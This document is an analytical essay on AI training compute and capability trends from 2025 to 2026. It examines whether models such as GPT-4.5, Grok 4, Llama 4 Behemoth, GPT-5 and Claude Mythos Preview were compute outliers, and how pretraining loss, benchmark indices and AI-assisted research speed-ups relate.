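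*Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, describes GPT-4.5 as "widely seen as disappointing". Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told the newsletter he believed OpenAI considered it worse at coding than the much smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. OpenAI may have had high expectations for GPT-4.5, since Epoch thinks it was probably also an attempt to build GPT-5.

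### Why GPT-4.5 could disappoint and still be on trend

Anthropic's AECI supports the view that GPT-4.5 fell short. GPT-4.5 scored 137, behind o1 at 142.5 and o3 at 149. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three days earlier, scored 140.5 with about a sixth of the compute, by Epoch's estimates. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configurations and OpenAI's in their public ones, as 机器之心 notes, which somewhat favours Claude but doesn't affect the comparison with OpenAI's o1 and o3.

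Measured by pretraining loss, however, GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4o faster than OpenAI's usual pace. Its loss was 0.876, compared with 0.904 for GPT-4o and 0.902 for o3. Cotra and Denain estimate that loss at OpenAI usually fell by about 0.022 a year between 2022 and early 2026. At that rate, the improvement over GPT-4o would have taken about 15 months, but OpenAI released GPT-4.5 only nine months after GPT-4o. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.5, from April 2026, had a similar loss to GPT-4.5.

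A low loss alone doesn't prove that GPT-4.5 improved as much as a scaling law would predict, because the prediction depends on how fast loss should fall with compute on OpenAI's test data. OpenAI plotted its losses against dates. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would show whether the improvement matched the prediction.

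*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, by tmychow, includes a more direct test. Meta released eight Llama 3 models within eight months in 2024, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Its methods probably changed little in that time, so the differences in the models' benchmark scores should mostly reflect compute. From those differences, tmychow estimated how much a model should gain from ten times as much pretraining, and found that GPT-4.5's gain over GPT-4 matched or exceeded that estimate.

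This is decent evidence that pretraining still worked, but the test is too easy for two reasons. First, it ignores two years of better methods. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, GPT-4.5 had about 80 times GPT-4's effective compute and should have gained more than a tenfold increase would predict. Second, Meta made the smallest Llama models partly by training them to imitate larger ones, so they perform better than their own compute would predict. That flattens the trend and lowers the gain expected of GPT-4.5.

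GPT-4.5 could be both roughly on trend and a disappointment, because a scaling law compares a model with smaller models that the developer trained in the same way. It doesn't predict how a large conventional model will compare with a smaller one that has also learned to reason. Epoch illustrates this with rough costs. OpenAI might have spent $200 million on pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training. With the new reasoning methods, the same post-training budget could give the same overall performance after only $20 million of pretraining. GPT-4.5 could therefore have improved as much as expected from ten times the compute and still been matched by a model that cost about a ninth as much.

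gleech, in a review of AI in 2025, puts the advantage of post-training at about 30 times. Neither figure is precise, and the advantage varies a lot by subject. In mathematics it was so large that even the conventional DeepSeek-V3 did slightly better than GPT-4.5 on AIME, with 39% against 37%. DeepSeek used 2.79 million GPU-hours for V3, and Epoch's lowest figures for GPT-4.5 imply 86 million. DeepSeek had trained V3 partly on text from one of its reasoning models, which probably accounts for much of this.

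When GPT-4 came out in 2023, there was no cheap alternative of this kind. According to Epoch AI, it led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year, longer than any model since. GPT-4.5 increased compute by a similar multiple, but a better use for the money had just appeared. OpenAI expected models like GPT-4.5 to be a stronger foundation for reasoning. A reasoning version would have been the real test of the extra pretraining, but OpenAI never released one.

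### Grok 3 and Grok 4

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 3 ten days before GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 4.6e26 FLOP, 15 times as much as Grok 2 and about twice as much as GPT-4.5. Grok 3 went straight to first place on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers, but GPT-4.5 drew level within about two weeks. It doesn't seem to have led Epoch's index. o1 held first place there for a little over three months, which, counted from its full release in December 2024, lasts until after Grok 3 appeared.

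Grok 4 followed in July 2025. Epoch's estimate is about 5e26 FLOP, hardly more than for Grok 3. Epoch also puts the cost of training at around $500 million. At $2 per GPU-hour and 35% utilisation, that would pay for

250 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 1e15 × 0.35 ≈ 3e26 FLOP

so 5e26 may be a little high but is the right order of magnitude. Some people have suggested 1e27, a claim that Transformer calls dubious.

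The two models differed most in the amount of reinforcement learning. According to a comment in tdko's forum thread, xAI said it had spent similar amounts of compute on pretraining and reinforcement learning. Epoch had assumed that the extra training for OpenAI's first reasoning models took between 1% and 30% as much compute as training the base model.

It isn't clear whether "similar amounts" refers to operations or chip time. If xAI built Grok 4 on Grok 3's pretraining and then performed as many operations again, the total would be 9.2e26, close to the disputed figure. If xAI meant chip time, and reinforcement learning, which uses chips less efficiently, performs a quarter as many operations per chip-hour, the total would be 5.8e26, much nearer to Epoch's estimate.

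Grok 4 did take the lead on some measures. According to the same comment, its METR time horizon was about the same as that of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later model with a horizon of 113 minutes. o3's was 92 minutes. GPT-5, which OpenAI released four weeks after Grok 4, reached 137 minutes. Grok 4 never set a record on the broader Epoch index, and Epoch AI's list of record-holders goes directly from OpenAI's o3-pro, released in June 2025, to GPT-5 in August.

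Grok 4 was among the best models for about a month, at a very high cost. Transformer reports that it wasn't much better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks xAI "tried to brute force their way to a result" while its competitors were investing in better algorithms.

gleech lists Grok 4 beside GPT-4.5 as a disappointment for pretraining, which doesn't quite fit. GPT-4.5 lacked reasoning training, while Grok 4 had more of it than almost any model before. If xAI's methods were less efficient than its rivals', as Lohn suggests, the lesson of Grok 4 is that a developer can waste compute in either stage.

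### Llama 4 Behemoth

In April 2025, Meta released two Llama 4 models and announced a larger one, Behemoth, which was still in training. Behemoth had almost 2 trillion parameters, and Meta said it already beat GPT-4.5 on several mathematics and science tests. Meta had also trained the two smaller models to imitate Behemoth's outputs.

The parameter count made the model sound enormous. But Behemoth is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 288 billion of its parameters for each token. With about 30 trillion training tokens, the usual rule gives

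6 × 288e9 × 30e12 = 5.2e25 FLOP

which is also Epoch's preliminary figure. That is only 1.4 times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model from the year before, and about a ninth of Grok 3's. (In September 2025 Epoch wrote that Behemoth had passed three times GPT-4's compute, which would be 6.3e25. It may have raised its estimate as training went on.)

In May 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta had postponed Behemoth's release because its engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. Meta still hadn't released it by the end of the year. Epoch judged that Behemoth hadn't clearly outperformed competitors' best models, though outsiders were never able to check Meta's scores.

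We know about Behemoth only because Meta announced it before it was finished. If Meta had waited for the final results, it could have quietly shelved the model, and the run would probably be missing from the record, as other unreleased models are. The record still omits Behemoth's use as a teacher model, because the compute figures for the two smaller models cover only their own training.

### GPT-5's smaller training run

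Each new GPT generation had used roughly 100 times the training compute of the one before. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, the same increase would have meant about 2e27 FLOP. Epoch thinks GPT-5 very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5.

Epoch's explanation starts with the better returns on post-training, which show why OpenAI preferred to put extra compute there, but not why it didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 or train a smaller model for long enough to use as much compute. Epoch thinks OpenAI wasn't ready to do either. Reinforcement learning at that scale needs many good problems and many experiments, and experiments take longer on a bigger model because the model has to run throughout its own training. OpenAI also had little time. Anthropic's models were beating its own at coding, and many people had expected a GPT-5 as early as November 2023.

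Epoch estimated this from outside the company, and the estimate covers only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was on course to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so Epoch thinks GPT-5 probably used more compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) calls the model "a significant leap in intelligence" over all its predecessors, but by Epoch AI's index it was ordinary progress over o3-pro, released two months earlier. GPT-5 scores 150 points and o3-pro scores 148.75, with an interval from 146.9 to 153.7. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, the expected gain over two months is about two points.

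GPT-5 was a much larger step for people who had only used GPT-4o. OpenAI's o3 was already 22 AECI points ahead of GPT-4o, and the jump with GPT-5 was partly one of access, as with the original ChatGPT, because OpenAI now gave every ChatGPT user a reasoning model.

### Larger than the last model, but not above the trend

The table compares each model with its developer's earlier one and with the line through GPT-3 that grows fivefold a year.

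| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of earlier model | Multiple of frontier trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3, February 2025 | 4.6e26 | 15 (Grok 2) | 0.7 |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | 2.1e26 | 10 (GPT-4) | 0.3 |
| Llama 4 Behemoth, April 2025 | 5.2e25 | 1.4 (Llama 3.1 405B) | 0.07 |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | about 5e26 | 1.1 (Grok 3) | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | below 2.1e26 | below 1 (GPT-4.5) | below 0.2 |

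None of these three models is above the trend line for training compute. GPT-4.5 used ten times as much compute as GPT-4, but it came out almost two years later, and the trend grows about 23-fold in that time.

The result depends on the growth rate and the starting model. At fourfold a year, the low end of Epoch's interval, GPT-4.5 would be almost exactly on trend and Grok 3 would be at about twice the trend. If the trend instead starts from Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra of December 2023, the largest earlier model in Epoch's list, Grok 3 is at about 1.3 times the trend. GPT-4.5 would be at about 20 times the large-scale trend from the 2022 dataset and Grok 3 at about 45 times, but by 2025 training compute had been growing much faster than that trend for years.

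Grok 3 is therefore the strongest candidate for a compute outlier, though the case for it is weak. GPT-4.5 was large for an OpenAI model but not unusually large for a frontier model. Behemoth was not unusually large by either standard, so its failure is very weak evidence about what happens to extreme outliers.

The comparison does show that the largest models were no longer reliably the best. Epoch notes that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, while compute for the largest runs was growing fivefold a year. A list of the leading models of 2025 based on training compute would have omitted o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

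### Had pretraining stalled?

From late 2024, headline writers declared that scaling was dead. In January 2025 Caputo wrote that the pretraining paradigm "may be hitting a wall". GPT-4.5's reception and GPT-5's smaller training run seemed to confirm this. But people who said that pretraining had stalled could have meant either that more of it no longer helped or that companies had stopped doing more of it.

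Companies had good practical reasons to pause. By You's estimates, OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and a run of 1e27 FLOP would need at least 200,000. At 35% utilisation, the run would take 200,000 H100s over five months. OpenAI needed many of the same chips to serve its users and run experiments. Training a model a hundred times larger every two years would also require ten times as much capacity every year, which You considered unrealistic. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, argued that the pause in pretraining would last only until the easy gains from reasoning ran out.

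The losses that Pachocki published in November 2026 mostly support this explanation. Raschka took them as proof that pretraining had never plateaued and had merely become boring. This is right about what pretraining could do, since GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than the models around it. But the losses of OpenAI's other models stayed nearly flat until 2026, so the claim is less accurate about what the company did.

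The evidence that more pretraining would have helped in 2025 comes largely from one model. According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that it had little test data. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the pattern. Epoch expected the pause to be temporary and predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

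## Claude Mythos Preview and the faster progress of 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but decided not to release it publicly because it was so good at breaking into software. It gave access only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme to secure important software before attackers had similar tools. On Anthropic's own index, Mythos Preview was a clear jump over the company's earlier models. Anthropic has not disclosed the model's training compute, so any judgement about whether it was also a compute outlier depends on outside guesses and the choice of comparison group.

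### How far above the trend it was

Anthropic fitted a straight line to the AECI scores of its eight successive best models up to Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. The line rises by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above it:

5.8 / 13.6 ≈ 0.43 years

or about five months of progress. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released nine days later, was only about 1.0 point above the line, within the error bars. If Anthropic had found better methods that helped all its models, Opus 4.7 should have benefited too, unless the methods came too late for it. Its ordinary score suggests that the gain came from something specific to Mythos Preview. Size is the obvious candidate, because leaked documents had described a new tier of models larger than Opus.

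Anthropic also compared the slopes before and after a chosen date. With the break at Opus 4.5, the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. The second result is less reliable because only two months separate Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview, so an error of two points in either score changes the slope by about 12 points a year. The distance above the older trend is a better measure of the jump.

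### Mythos Preview in cybersecurity

Anthropic's main claim was about cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index, using a modified ECI method. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from the same month, was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

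Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did about equally well on several tests, and some people had argued that they were about equally good overall. One reason is that early testers had an unfinished version of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5. Another is that some of the tests were too easy. In CyberGym, for example, a model gets descriptions of 1,507 past software flaws and has to write code that triggers a crash. The best models were already near the highest score possible given the errors in the test, so even a much stronger model could not have scored far above trend.

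The gap is larger on harder tests. On CyScenarioBench, where a model has to carry out a whole attack, Mythos Preview succeeded in 29.2% of runs and the later Claude Opus 4.8 in 16.6%. On Cooling Tower, a simulated network built by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it.

Most of these benchmarks test exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. There is weaker evidence that Mythos Preview was a jump in finding flaws. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for this work, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software whose maintainers had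 already used several AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploiting flaws, but that its advantage in finding them is unclear. The model's seven-month lead on Epoch's cyber index probably overstates how unusual it was in general, because Epoch built the index to check a claim about the skill Mythos Preview was already famous for. On Anthropic's broader index, the lead was about five months.

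### Was Mythos Preview a compute outlier?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guessed that Anthropic used about 1e27 FLOP to train Mythos Preview. That would be twice the estimate for Grok 4, but not obviously above the frontier trend. A trend line through GPT-3 that grows fivefold a year reaches 3.9e27 FLOP by April 2026. With fourfold growth, the low end of Epoch's interval, it reaches 1.1e27 FLOP, which is close to Greenblatt's figure.

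In a reply in backslashN's thread, the forum writer Vladimir Nesov uses a lower guess of 3e26 FLOP as a working figure for Claude Fable 5, the June 2026 public model from the same family. The table shows both values as multiples of several comparison points.

| What Mythos Preview is compared with | If it used 1e27 FLOP | If it used 3e26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Line through GPT-3, growing fivefold a year | 0.3 | 0.08 |
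| Line through GPT-3, growing fourfold a year | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Grok 4 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Line through Claude 3.7 Sonnet, growing fivefold a year | 5 | 1.5 |
| A Claude model trained with 1e26 FLOP | 10 | 3 |
| Large-scale trend from the 2022 dataset | 39 | 12 |

The line through Claude 3.7 Sonnet starts from Epoch's estimate of the model's training compute, about 3.4e25 FLOP in February 2025. The line is a rough estimate of Anthropic's own trend and is probably too low, because Sonnet was a mid-sized model.

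Mythos Preview's training compute was therefore probably not an outlier among frontier models, but it may well have been one for Anthropic. The best comparison group depends on which capability jump is being explained. The 5.8 points are a lead over Anthropic's earlier models, so the compute comparison should also be with those models. On that comparison, the jump seems to have coincided with a compute outlier, if Greenblatt is roughly right. Epoch's cyber index covers the whole industry, so the comparison there should be with the industry's largest training runs, and Mythos Preview's compute was probably ordinary among those.

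### Claude models below 1e26 FLOP

Outsiders seem to have overestimated the compute behind Anthropic's other models. Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models were trained with less than 1e26 FLOP, and some of the models his statement covers had advanced the frontier of capabilities. A model trained with 1e26 FLOP in April 2026 would have used about a fortieth of the compute projected by growth of fivefold a year from GPT-3, or a tenth of that projected by fourfold growth.

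Nesov's estimates show how large the overestimate could be. Nesov had assumed that the Opus 4 models used 650 billion parameters for each token and trained on 120 tokens per parameter. After McCandlish's statement, Nesov revised these to 450 billion and 60. By the usual rule, the two versions give

6 × 650e9 × (120 × 650e9) ≈ 3.0e26 FLOP

6 × 450e9 × (60 × 450e9) ≈ 7.3e25 FLOP

Nesov's compute estimate fell by a factor of four, but the implied number of chips only halved, from about 50,000 H100s to 25,000. Nesov had first assumed that Anthropic stored numbers in 8 bits during training and now thinks it used 16. An H100 does 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so the same chip time gives about half as much compute at 16 bits. For closed models, this factor of two remains uncertain even if the guess about the hardware is correct.

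According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms and concluded that compute tracks the capability frontier less closely than outsiders expect. He argued that laws that apply only above 1e26 FLOP could fail to cover some capable models, and said that Anthropic had recommended a threshold of 1e25 since June. His account makes Anthropic look good, as the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. But he was in a position to know the figures, and he expected the lower threshold to bring more of Anthropic's own models under regulation.

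The statement doesn't show how much compute Mythos Preview used, because it covers only "most" models. It also isn't clear whether McCandlish counted Mythos Preview as released, since the public never got access to it. Nesov thinks the Mythos and Fable models probably used more than 1e26 FLOP, and that several of the Opus models used less.

If Nesov is right, Opus 4.6, which was Anthropic's best model in February 2026 and lay directly on the company's capability trend, used less compute than Epoch estimates for GPT-4.5, released a year earlier. In that case, Anthropic's ordinary progress did not need unusually large training runs. Mythos Preview, the only model well above the trend, may also be the only one Anthropic trained with much more compute.

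### OpenAI's pretraining losses

OpenAI's pretraining also changed in 2026. The losses that Pachocki published in November cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out code from OpenAI's own codebase. Cotra and Denain, at METR, fitted two connected straight lines to them:

- from 2022 to February 2026, loss fell by about 0.022 a year
- after February 2026, it fell by about 0.156 a year

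In the later period, loss fell as much in seven weeks as it previously had in a year. The exact ratio of 7.1 depends on how the trend is fitted, and METR gives a range of four to ten times, as reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Only some of the 13 models came out after the break, so each of those later models strongly affects the later slope.

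overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the values. GPT-4's loss was about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural-log units, the probability a model typically gives to the correct next token rose from about 40% to 47%. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, objected that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

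#### A catch-up after a long pause

The simplest explanation, which *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) calls the "null hypothesis to beat", is that OpenAI had fallen behind in pretraining and then caught up. OpenAI had largely failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, known internally as Spud, as two years of research producing results at once. Spud appeared almost exactly when METR's line bends. In another five or six months, OpenAI could have trained a larger model with the chips it had gained in the meantime.

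The published values fit the catch-up explanation well. Loss fell by about 0.08 in the year between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then by another 0.15 in the roughly three and a half years from GPT-4 to the model at 0.76. That later drop averages about 0.04 a year, so OpenAI's progress since GPT-4 was slower on average than in the year before it. The sharp bend comes from a long flat stretch followed by a steep one, as a catch-up would produce. If OpenAI was catching up, the steep stretch should end once it had used up its backlog of ideas and chips.

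#### More compute or better methods

A catch-up could consist of more compute, better methods or both. GPT-4.5 allows a rough test. Its loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and by Epoch's estimates it used between 4 and 21 times as much compute. That makes the reduction at most 0.045 for each tenfold increase. Getting from GPT-4.5's loss of 0.876 to 0.76 with compute alone would therefore take at least

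10^(0.116 / 0.045) ≈ 380 times the compute

or about 8e28 FLOP. At 35% utilisation, that would occupy more than 17 million H100s for five months. The calculation relies on a single pair of models, and the two may have differed in more than compute. But the result is so far beyond what OpenAI could have done that extra compute can't be the whole explanation.

Much of the improvement must then come from better training methods, better data or the way OpenAI measured loss. Pachocki favours better methods as the explanation and wrote that a "similar avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements" could arrive as soon as 2027. Nesov, an outside observer, infers from Anthropic's loss curve that new methods in 2026 were worth about as much as tripling the compute. If OpenAI's methods improved by a similar amount, they would account for only a small part of a factor of 380.

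#### The choice of test data

The test data may exaggerate the change, because OpenAI measured loss only on code from its own codebase. If it trained its 2026 models on more code, or on code more like its own, their loss on this test would fall faster than their loss on text in general. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), Anthropic made a similar point about using loss to set limits on AI development, since a company can change the measured loss by how it arranges training or formats the test.

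Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published on 4 December, is a partial check because it uses different data. Techkoll reports that METR's researchers think Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. They attribute part of the difference to the earlier years, when Anthropic's loss kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. This supports the catch-up explanation for OpenAI and makes it less likely that the whole acceleration is an artefact of one test. The two companies' loss values aren't comparable, so the sizes of their accelerations may not be either.

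### Capability scores rose faster, but not seven times faster

OpenAI's models improved from February 2026, but by much less than a sevenfold acceleration would suggest if lower loss translated directly into capability. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 gives Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, five points above the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A week later, Epoch reported that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched that score.

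| Model | Date | ECI score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 152 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 |
| GPT-6 Astra | autumn 2026 | 169 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | about 174 |

The two scores from 2025 come from Epoch AI's table, which puts Gemini 3 Pro between 151.5 and 158.4. The best score rose by 20 points in just under a year, compared with about 14 points a year earlier on. OpenAI's best score rose by about 22 points in eleven months, or 24 a year, which is less than twice the earlier pace. These rates are imprecise because each depends on two scores that could be off by several points.

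METR has its own capability index, the MCI. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich noted that neither the ECI nor the MCI has a break matching the one in OpenAI's loss.

A METR research note suggests that models differ in two abilities. One is predicting the next token well, which pretraining loss measures. The other is making good use of many tokens, for example by working through a problem at length before answering. Both raise benchmark scores. OpenAI's progress in 2024 and 2025 came mostly from the second, which hardly affects loss, and in 2026 more of it may have come from the first. Such a shift would bend the loss curve sharply but leave the capability trend much smoother. Techkoll stresses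 that this is a hypothesis, and METR reviews research notes less thoroughly than its full reports.

The suggestion agrees with the earlier finding that o1 and o3 gained many points at nearly constant loss. Capability rose quickly while OpenAI's loss was flat, and it did not speed up nearly as much when loss began to fall steeply. Both mismatches make it hard to infer capability from pretraining alone.

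### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence of acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR access to internal data, including scores for unreleased models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

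Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose where they relied on redacted material. It also reported that much of that material had several plausible interpretations.

Outsiders can examine whether Mythos Preview was a single step or the start of a faster trend. A single step would raise later scores without changing the slope of the trend. METR's line through the recent AECI scores rises by about 29 points a year, and METR rejected a single step as the explanation. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph and found that a step at Mythos combined with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits well. That would mean progress did accelerate, but by less than in METR's account, and that part of the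 apparent speed-up came from the introduction of a larger kind of model. There are too few points to tell which explanation is right.

#### How much of the speed-up came from AI

nostalgebraist doubts that AI assistance is the main cause. Each company's capability trend roughly doubled in slope only once, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Nobody credited OpenAI's acceleration to AI coding assistants, which weren't good enough then. Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later. This would also explain why the industry's frontier has not doubled its speed twice. The change in late 2025 came before Mythos Preview, so a larger model can't explain all of it either.

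Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that AI helped but disputes how much. METR credits AI with 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli points out that faster researchers need more chips to test their ideas, and uses a formula from Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

If AI doubles research labour and nothing else changes, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.5. If Anthropic also doubles its compute for experiments, progress doubles, and the extra compute accounts for 45% of the gain on a log scale. With this correction, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half.

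The argument assumes that Anthropic increased its research compute in step with the help it got from AI, which nobody outside the company can confirm. Its total spending on compute makes this plausible. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that the company spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. OpenAI's spending grew threefold a year. These totals include the compute used to serve customers, so they don't show how much went into research.

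Still, a company that can spend at this rate but trains most of its models with less than 1e26 FLOP must be using nearly all of its compute on other work. That work includes experiments, which databases of training runs leave out, so some of the algorithmic progress that McCandlish described may have taken a great deal of compute to discover.

Anthropic's charts also include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. According to 机器之心, the November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and a capability score well above Fable 5.2's. Nesov suspects that this improvement comes from more efficient pretraining rather than a larger model. Nesov expects a larger model from a training run that Anthropic has postponed to January 2027, and guesses that the run will use about 1.5e27 FLOP. That would be at least fifteen times the compute of most 2026 Claude models,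 but only about a ninth of the value on the fivefold growth line through GPT-3 and half of the value on the fourfold line.

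## How well compute predicts capability across many models

Most of the models in the earlier sections are famous or expensive, and the compute figures for the newest are guesses. Studies of hundreds of models also include ordinary ones, so they give a better idea of how closely capability follows compute in general.

According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, David Owen's early study *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024) found that scores were moderately predictable from training compute. Scores roughly follow an S-curve and are hardest to forecast before models reach the steep part. Denain's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (2025) also found that scores rose with compute on two benchmarks, but newer models such as DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than older ones trained with equal compute. Denain left out many of the best models, including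 o1, because Epoch had no compute estimates for them.

### Compute's share of the differences

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, put numbers on this for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and fitted

log-odds of score = β × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

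The log-odds of a score p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at 50%. The period effect captures improvements that all developers share, and the remainder is specific to each model.

Compute explains 32% of the differences in capability among all the models and 45% among the 122 from major developers. The regression also includes period and developer, but it leaves 47% of the differences among all models unexplained. Where compute and release date overlap, the method divides the explained share between them, so the 32% does not measure what compute explains after controlling for date. The slope β is more useful for that purpose because it compares models from the same period and developer.

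| Models | Number | β, log-odds per tenfold compute | A score of 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 809 | 0.79 | 69% |
| Major developers | 122 | 0.89 | 71% |
| Major developers, smaller half by compute | 61 | 1.10 | 75% |
| Major developers, larger half by compute | 61 | 0.47 | 61% |

Among the larger models, a tenfold increase in compute is associated with less than half the capability gain seen among the smaller ones. Bad data may be part of the reason, because random errors in compute estimates flatten a fitted slope, and the estimates are worst for large closed models.

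The paper's headline result is much stronger, with compute explaining 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. That depends on a few doubtful figures. Between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the best models at the start and end of the data, the score rose by 2.5 log-odds, and the regression credits compute with 2.9, more than the whole gain. But Mertens and colleagues put GPT-4.5 at 10^27.6 FLOP, which is 19 times Epoch's estimate. With Epoch's figure, compute contributes

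0.79 × (26.3 − 23.9) ≈ 1.9

or about three-quarters of the gain.

They also repeated the analysis without outside estimates for closed models. This made DeepSeek-V3, which they put at 10^25.8 FLOP, the last model in the comparison. They seem to have counted all 671 billion of its parameters, although it uses only 37 billion for each token. Correcting this divides its compute by 18 and lowers compute's contribution from 1.5 to about 0.5 of the 1.8 log-odds gain. Compute's share of frontier progress could therefore be anywhere from about a quarter to three-quarters, depending on which model the comparison ends with.

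Mertens and colleagues also excluded ten reasoning models, including o1, because their data didn't cover the compute those models use to answer questions. The exclusion is sensible, but it makes the study's frontier unusual by removing some of the clearest capability jumps made with ordinary compute. They report that including these models makes frontier progress less dependent on scale, though scale remains the largest factor.

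### Distance above both trends

For compute outliers, the important question is whether a model's distance above the compute trend predicts its distance above the capability trend. A strong overall correlation doesn't answer it, because compute and capability both rise over time. Suppose the distances from the two trends were completely unrelated. Compute would still seem to explain a share of the differences in capability equal to

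(share of compute differences explained by date) × (share of capability differences explained by date)

In Epoch's regression on notable models, date explains 60% of the variation in log compute. Suppose date also explained 80% of the variation in capability, and compute and capability were related only through date. Compute would then seem to explain 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of the variation in capability, but knowing that a model used ten times the trend level of compute for its date would not help predict its score.

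Epoch AI gives a similar warning about correlations between benchmarks, which are higher when the data cover many years because "models separated by years differ on almost any task". It adds that capability correlates strongly with both compute and release date, so the correlations between benchmarks depend on which models one includes. The capability trend also depends on this choice. Since September 2024, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year, but Epoch AI puts the figure for non-reasoning models at only 6. A non-reasoning model that improves on its predecessor by 10 points in a year is therefore behind the overall trend but ahead of the trend for non-reasoning models.

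#### Models released at the same time

Comparing models released at nearly the same time helps remove the effect of time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* lists capability scores on its own scale, where the frontier rises by about 0.55 units a year. Claude 3.7 Sonnet again beats GPT-4.5, which was released the same week and trained with far more compute, by 2.22 to 2.09. GPT-5 beats Grok 4, which was released four weeks earlier and trained with about five times the compute, by 2.65 to 2.51. These pairs are hand-picked, and GPT-4.5 lacked reasoning training.

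Models from the same family give the opposite result. Within Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, where Meta used the same methods for every size, capability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

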